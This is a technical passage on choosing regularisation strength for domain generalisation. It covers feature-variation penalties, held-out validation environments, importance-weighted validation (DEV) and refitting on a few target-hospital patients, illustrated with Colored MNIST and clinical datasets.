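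Keeping a network close to its pretrained weights is a form of regularisation. Leaving the network unchanged is equivalent to an infinitely strong penalty on moving away from those weights, while ERM applies no such penalty. On the well aligned images of PACS, the unchanged network scored 98.5% and ERM 87.1%, so a strong penalty would have been better than none. On the poorly aligned images of Terra Incognita, the unchanged network scored 4.5% and ERM 16.5%. The best strength therefore depends on how well pre-training covers the test images, and cross-validation can estimate it only if pre-training covers the held-out training environments about as well as the test environment.

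Choosing on the training environments may do more harm where coverage is poor. Teterwak and colleagues tested two methods that average a network's weights over part of its training. SWAD chooses which part using the loss on held-out data from the training environments, while model parameter averaging starts after a set number of steps. SWAD scored 1.2 points lower than model parameter averaging on well aligned images and 1.9 points lower on poorly aligned ones. Teterwak and colleagues attribute SWAD's weaker result on poorly aligned images to overfitting to the training environments. That is plausible, but the two gaps are too similar to be strong evidence for it.

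A good average on these benchmarks may therefore be due more to pre-training than to the choice of $\lambda$. This matters particularly for the pathology laboratory, because general image collections contain few slides of lymph-node tissue. Of the five benchmarks, the pretrained CLIP network did worst without fine-tuning on Terra Incognita, and DomainBed's ERM networks, pretrained on ImageNet, also had their largest oracle gap there. One benchmark cannot establish a connection, but gaps measured on familiar kinds of photograph may underestimate the gaps on unfamiliar ones.

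## Selection with other information about the shift

A pathology laboratory can choose $\lambda$ using information other than accuracy in the training environments. It can measure how much its networks' internal features differ between hospitals, which takes no new data. It might also have labelled slides from one more hospital, unlabelled slides from the hospital that will use the network, or a few labelled slides from that hospital. These kinds of information come progressively closer to the test environment, but each helps only under an extra assumption.

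### Penalising features that vary between environments

Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, choose the candidate that combines high pooled-validation accuracy with features that vary little between training environments. A feature is a single number that the network computes from an input, such as one output of its last hidden layer. The variation of feature $\phi$ is

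$$V(\phi)=\max_{y}\;\max_{e,e'}\;\rho\big(P_e(\phi\mid y),\,P_{e'}(\phi\mid y)\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The formula compares images with the same label across every pair of training environments and keeps the largest difference. With $V_f$ for the average over the network's features, the rule selects the candidate with the highest

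$$A_f - r_0\,V_f,$$

where $A_f$ is pooled-validation accuracy.

The right weight $r_0$ depends on how much the features will vary in new environments, which nobody can observe in advance. Ye, Xie and colleagues therefore set it to the standard deviation of accuracy $A_f$ divided by the standard deviation of variation $V_f$. They calculate both using only candidates within 10 points of the best accuracy, because a very large penalty can ruin a network and distort the ratio. This weight makes one standard deviation of variation count as much as one standard deviation of accuracy.

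The rule relies on the assumption that a feature which separates the classes and varies little among the training environments will also vary little elsewhere. If that holds and the network's last layer is linear, the worst loss over all environments exceeds the worst training-environment loss by at most a constant times $s(V)$. Here $V$ is the largest variation of any normalised linear combination of features, and $s$ is an increasing function with $s(0)=0$ that limits how much variation can grow. On Office-Home, a plot of about two million features showed that some varied little in training but a lot in the test environment, so no such $s$ exists for all of them. Without the features that separate the classes poorly, such an $s$ did exist. This check needs test data, so a laboratory cannot run it beforehand.

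For each test environment, they trained 200 networks with five algorithms and various penalties, learning rates and training lengths. The table gives average test accuracy in per cent.

| Benchmark | Accuracy only | Accuracy and variation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 84.91 | 86.57 | 1.66 |
| Office-Home | 67.09 | 68.09 | 1.00 |
| VLCS | 75.69 | 76.32 | 0.63 |

Accuracy rose in nine of the twelve test environments, fell in one and stayed the same in two, where both rules picked the same network. Nine or more gains in ten changes would have a probability of about 1% if gains and losses were equally likely and the changes were independent, but they are not independent because test environments in the same benchmark share training data. Three environments account for almost three quarters of the total gain. The candidates also came from several algorithms, so part of the gain may come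 from choosing a better algorithm rather than a better $\lambda$.

In Colored MNIST, the distribution of colour given the label differs by 0.1 between the 90% and 80% environments, while that of shape does not differ. The colour predictor therefore scores $0.85-0.1\,r_0$ and the shape predictor 0.75, so the variation term makes the rule pick shape if $r_0$ exceeds 1. With only these two candidates, the estimated $r_0$ is exactly 1 and the scores tie, so the choice would depend on what other candidates were added. If colour agreed with the label for every training image, the colour predictor would have perfect accuracy and zero variation, and the rule would pick it for any $r_0$.

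A constant feature also has zero variation, so it lowers the average without making the network any more robust. Suppose a network has 100 features, each with a variation of 0.3, and we add 100 constant ones that the last layer ignores. $V_f$ drops from 0.30 to 0.15, and at $r_0=0.5$ the score rises by 7.5 points, although every prediction is unchanged. A strong penalty (large $\lambda$) can switch features off, and the selection score would then rise for that reason alone. The accuracy term gives some protection, since a network with only constant features can do no more than guess. Averaging only over features that separate the classes, as the theory requires, would be safer.

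Averaging over single features can also miss a change in how features vary together. Ye, Xie and colleagues acknowledge this, but their example does not work under their own definition, because one of its two features has mean 4 in one environment and −4 in the other for the same label. A working example has two features, each with variance 1 and with mean 1 for one label and −1 for the other. Given the label, their correlation is 0.9 in one environment and −0.9 in the other. Each feature on its own has the same distribution in both environments, so $V_f$ is zero. But a classifier that uses the sign of their sum is right about 85% of the time in the first environment and almost always in the second.

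### Reserving one more labelled environment

A simpler approach is to keep one labelled environment out of training and use it for selection. *OoD-Bench*, a benchmark by Ye and colleagues (a different first author with the same surname), does this for two of its datasets, so the validation data follow neither the training nor the test distribution. The assumption is that a model that does well on one unfamiliar environment will do well on another.

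*OoD-Bench* uses this rule instead of leave-one-environment-out cross-validation, partly to save computation and partly because leaving out one of two or three environments removes much of the training data. However, the reserved environment is never used for training either, and it provides only one measurement of each candidate, while cross-validation would provide several. A laboratory that reserves more than one environment again has to choose between selecting by the mean and selecting by the worst case.

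One of the two datasets is NICO, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles against different backgrounds. In the training environments, nearly all the animals are in forests or on grass and nearly all the vehicles are on snow or beaches. A classifier that uses only the background would be right for 98% and 95% of the images in the two training environments, 50% in the validation environment and 10% in the test environment. The validation environment removes the advantage of relying on the background, even though it does not closely resemble the test environment.

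The organisers of VisDA, a competition in adapting classifiers from synthetic images to real photographs, released a separate labelled validation set. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a compromise, because the organisers could not publish the test labels, and the training labels were of limited use for model selection.

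Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, directly compared a validation environment with pooled validation. One task was to predict from the first 48 hours of records whether an intensive-care patient would die in hospital. They trained on patients from three regions of the United States, validated on patients from hospitals with no recorded region, and tested on patients from the South. They tried ten random settings in each search and repeated every search five times for each of eight algorithms.

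The misleading feature added to the data was a copy of the true outcome, flipped for a random share of patients. It matched the true outcome for 50% of validation patients and 10% of test patients. The table gives the AUC in the test region. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| How often the copy is right in the three training regions (%) | ERM, pooled | ERM, validation environment | IRM, pooled | IRM, validation environment |
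|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 90, 80 | 0.305 | 0.678 | 0.347 | 0.733 |
| 80, 70, 60 | 0.694 | 0.697 | 0.704 | 0.748 |
| 60, 50, 40 | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.862 | 0.868 |
| No copy added | 0.879 | 0.871 | 0.870 | 0.851 |

The validation environment made a large difference only when the copy was very reliable in training. In another version, Zhang and colleagues added outcome-related noise to patients' weight at admission. Across both versions, selecting with the validation environment gave a higher AUC in 43 of 56 comparisons. With the strongest noise, the selected models were still mostly worse than guessing. ERM's AUC rose from 0.209 to 0.492, with a standard deviation of 0.181 over the five repetitions. Selecting with the validation environment avoided the worst candidates, but the ten candidates may not have included a good one.

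The result was the opposite on unmodified data. Across eight algorithms and three tasks (predicting deaths and two chest X-ray tasks), selecting on the validation environment gave a lower AUC in 19 of 24 comparisons. The average loss was less than 0.01, smaller than most of the standard deviations. Noise is a possible cause for the death predictions, since the validation group had only 1,846 patients, of whom about 234 died. It is a less likely cause for the X-rays, where the validation set had 112,120 images. That set came from a hospital in the United States and the test set from one abroad, so selecting on it may have favoured models with the wrong properties.

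Zhang and colleagues say the gains on modified data were to be expected, because they had placed the validation environment between the training and test environments. They knew which feature would be misleading and in which direction its relation to the outcome would change. Someone who builds or picks a validation environment without that knowledge has to guess, much as someone who sets $\gamma$ in anchor regression has to guess the size of the next shift.

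On Colored MNIST, the guess is about how often colour will agree with the label. If it agrees for a share $v$ of the validation images, the colour predictor scores $v$ and the shape predictor scores 75%. Validation therefore selects shape when $v$ is below 75% and colour when $v$ is above 75%. If shape is selected and colour then agrees with the label for 85% of test images, test accuracy is 10 points lower than it would have been with colour. A validation environment that rotated the digits but left the colours unchanged would still select colour, however unfamiliar the images looked.

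Zhang and colleagues recommend selecting on the environment, or combination of environments, closest to the one where the model will run. This is sensible if the laboratory knows where that is. The best choice also depends on whether there is a shift. The South turned out to differ little from the other regions, and the AUC there was highest when the invariance penalty's weight was so small that training was equivalent to ERM.

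### Weighting validation errors by unlabelled test inputs

If the laboratory has unlabelled slides from the new hospital, it can see how they differ from the training slides. Using the new slides to choose $\lambda$ is unsupervised domain adaptation, not domain generalisation, so the results do not belong in a comparison of domain generalisation methods.

Let $p(x)$ be the density of inputs in the training environments and $q(x)$ their density in the test environment. Importance-weighted validation gives each labelled validation example the weight $w(x)=q(x)/p(x)$, so that inputs common in the test environment count for more. The estimated test loss is

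$$\hat R_w(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)\,\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big).$$

When each validation example's loss is weighted by $q/p$, where $p$ and $q$ are the input densities in the training and test environments, the expected average loss equals the true test loss, because the weighting turns an average over $p$ into an average over $q$. Every kind of input in the test environment must also occur in training, since otherwise no labelled example can represent it. The relation between input and label must also be the same in both environments.

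The weights are unknown, but a classifier that tells training inputs from test inputs can estimate them. If it assigns an input a probability $c(x)$ of coming from the test environment, the weight is

$$w(x)=\frac{n_{\text{train}}}{n_{\text{test}}}\cdot\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)},$$

where $n_{\text{train}}$ and $n_{\text{test}}$ are the numbers of inputs used to train that classifier.

The estimate can be very noisy. For a loss between 0 and 1, the variance of one weighted loss is at most $\mathbb E_p[w^2]-R^2$, where $R$ is the true test loss, and $\mathbb E_p[w^2]$ grows quickly as the two densities diverge. Suppose a new stain appears on 1% of training patches and 90% of test patches. A patch with the new stain then has a weight of 90, and any other patch a weight of about 0.1. Of 1,000 validation patches, about ten have the new stain, and these carry most of the weight. If the error rate is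 20% for both stains, the weighted estimate has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for the unweighted one.

You and colleagues reduce this noise in two ways. They compute the weights from the features of the network under evaluation, after it has adapted to the test inputs, because adaptation usually brings the two distributions closer together. They also use the fact that correct weights average 1. If the sample happened to contain 13 patches with the new stain instead of 10, the average weight would be about 1.27 and the estimated error about 25% instead of 20%. Their estimator subtracts the part of the error that this excess predicts:

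$$\hat R_{\text{DEV}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[w_i\ell_i+\eta\,(w_i-1)\big],\qquad \eta=-\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w\ell,w)}{\operatorname{Var}(w)}.$$

In the example $\eta$ is −0.2, which brings the estimate back to 20%. They call the method deep embedded validation (DEV).

The experiments used VisDA and Office-31, which has product pictures and photos from two kinds of camera. On Office-31 the candidates differed in learning rate and in the weight $\lambda$ of a term that aligns features between the two environments. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

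| Selection rule | VisDA | Office-31 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation error in the training environment | 66.36 | 82.58 |
| Importance weighting | 54.72 | 83.69 |
| DEV | 72.42 | 87.75 |
| Oracle | 72.55 | 88.16 |

On VisDA, ordinary importance weighting did almost 12 points worse than ignoring the test inputs. You et al. attribute this to unstable weights, because they had computed the weights from the features of a general pretrained network, which place synthetic and real images far apart. On Office-31, weighting helped on average but lost about three points in each direction of transfer between the two cameras. Their photos are so similar that weighting had little bias to remove and added noise.

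DEV came within half a point of the oracle on both datasets. This is unusually close, given that the oracle gap averaged 6.4 points in the medical-imaging comparison above.

The argument for DEV also has a gap. You et al. assume that the relation between input and label is the same in both environments and conclude that the estimate stays unbiased when the weights come from features. But a network can map different inputs to the same feature, such as training images of cats and test images of dogs. The relation between feature and label then differs between the environments even though the relation between image and label does not. A strong alignment penalty encourages this kind of overlap. In the extreme case the features have identical distributions, every weight is 1, and the estimate is the error in the training environment. DEV could then favour a $\lambda$ that is much too large.

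When the relation between input and label changes, weighting can make selection worse. In Colored MNIST with the 90% and 80% environments pooled, shape and colour point to the same label in 67.5% of training images but only 30% of images from the reversed environment. Exact weights are therefore 0.44 for images where they agree and 2.15 for the rest. The weighted accuracy is 74% for the colour predictor and 53% for the shape predictor, while their true accuracies in the reversed environment are 10% and 75%. Weighting widens the colour predictor's lead from 10 points to 21. The unlabelled images show that shape and colour now disagree more often, but not which of the two has stopped matching the label.

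### Tuning and refitting on a few labelled patients

Labels from the test environment settle that question, and a practitioner who has some can use them for training as well as selection. Londschien and colleagues did both with the intensive-care databases. For linear models, they started from the coefficients $\hat\beta_{\text{ext}}$ of a model trained on the other databases and minimised

$$\sum_{i\in\text{target}}\big(y_i-x_i^\top\beta\big)^2+\alpha\,\lVert\beta-\hat\beta_{\text{ext}}\rVert^2$$

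over the target hospital's patients, together with the usual elastic-net penalty. A very large $\alpha$ keeps the external model, and $\alpha=0$ fits the local patients without reference to it. This makes $\alpha$ another regularisation strength, which they chose together with $\gamma$ and the elastic-net settings by five-fold cross-validation on the target patients. For boosted trees, they kept the structure of each tree and replaced its predictions with a weighted average of the old values and values fitted to the target patients.

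They repeated this with random samples of 25, 35, 50 and more patients, using 20 samples of each size, and found that the best approach depended on the sample size. With very few target patients, using the external data alone works best, even for model selection. Five-fold cross-validation on 25 patients tests on only five at a time, so its choices are mostly noise. With more patients, refitting the external model works best. With enough patients, a model trained only on the target hospital works best, and the external data add nothing.

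The number of local patients at which one regime gives way to the next varies widely. For five databases, including eICU, which covers 207 American hospitals, a local model needed about 1,500 to 15,000 patients to match the external model, depending on the database and the task. The external data stopped being useful at around 10,000 to 50,000 local patients. For the Chinese children's hospital, the external data were worth only about 100 local patients in predicting creatinine or lactate, so a local model outperforms the external one with very few patients.

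Some of the larger figures are extrapolations. For example, the Amsterdam database has fewer than 9,000 patients for the creatinine task, and Londschien and colleagues extended the fitted curves beyond the data. They also used the same patients to choose $\gamma$ and refit the model, so the results do not show how much of the gain came from better selection alone.

The clinical comparison by Zhang and colleagues seems to contain all three regimes, although they did not set out to find them. They trained one model on the other environments, one on the test environment's own training data, and one on everything together. They call the last two oracles, but neither is an example of oracle selection. The table gives the AUC for ERM with pooled validation.

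| Task | External data only | Both | Target data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in intensive care | 0.879 | 0.878 | 0.852 |
| Eight findings on chest X-rays | 0.862 | 0.900 | 0.894 |
| Pneumonia on chest X-rays | 0.718 | 0.812 | 0.841 |

For predicting deaths, adding patients from the South made no difference, and training on them alone was worse, although the region has 10,827 patients. For the eight findings, training on both sources was slightly better than training on local images alone. For pneumonia, the external images seem to have hurt performance. Some of these differences are no larger than the standard deviations, but they fit the conclusion that the value of outside data depends on the task as well as the hospital.

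### What to record

To judge a selected model, a reader needs to know what information the selection used and when the practitioner obtained it. For every selection method, the reader needs the full candidate pool and when the practitioner fixed the selection rule relative to first seeing test results, while the other details needed depend on the method.

| Information used | What to record |
|---|---|
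| Variation between training environments | The layer that supplied the features, how $r_0$ was set, the share of nearly constant features, and the accuracy and variation of both the selected candidate and the most accurate one |
| A further labelled environment | Why it seemed a good stand-in, which other environments were available, how it differs from the training environments, its number of labelled examples, and whether it later joined the training data |
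| Unlabelled test inputs | Where and when they were collected, whether the final evaluation uses the same inputs, the largest weights, $\mathbb E_p[w^2]$, and the reasons for believing that the relation between input and label has not changed |
| Labelled test examples | The number of patients as well as the number of measurements, how they were sampled, which of them served for selection, refitting and evaluation, and the results of the external model and a purely local model on the same evaluation patients |
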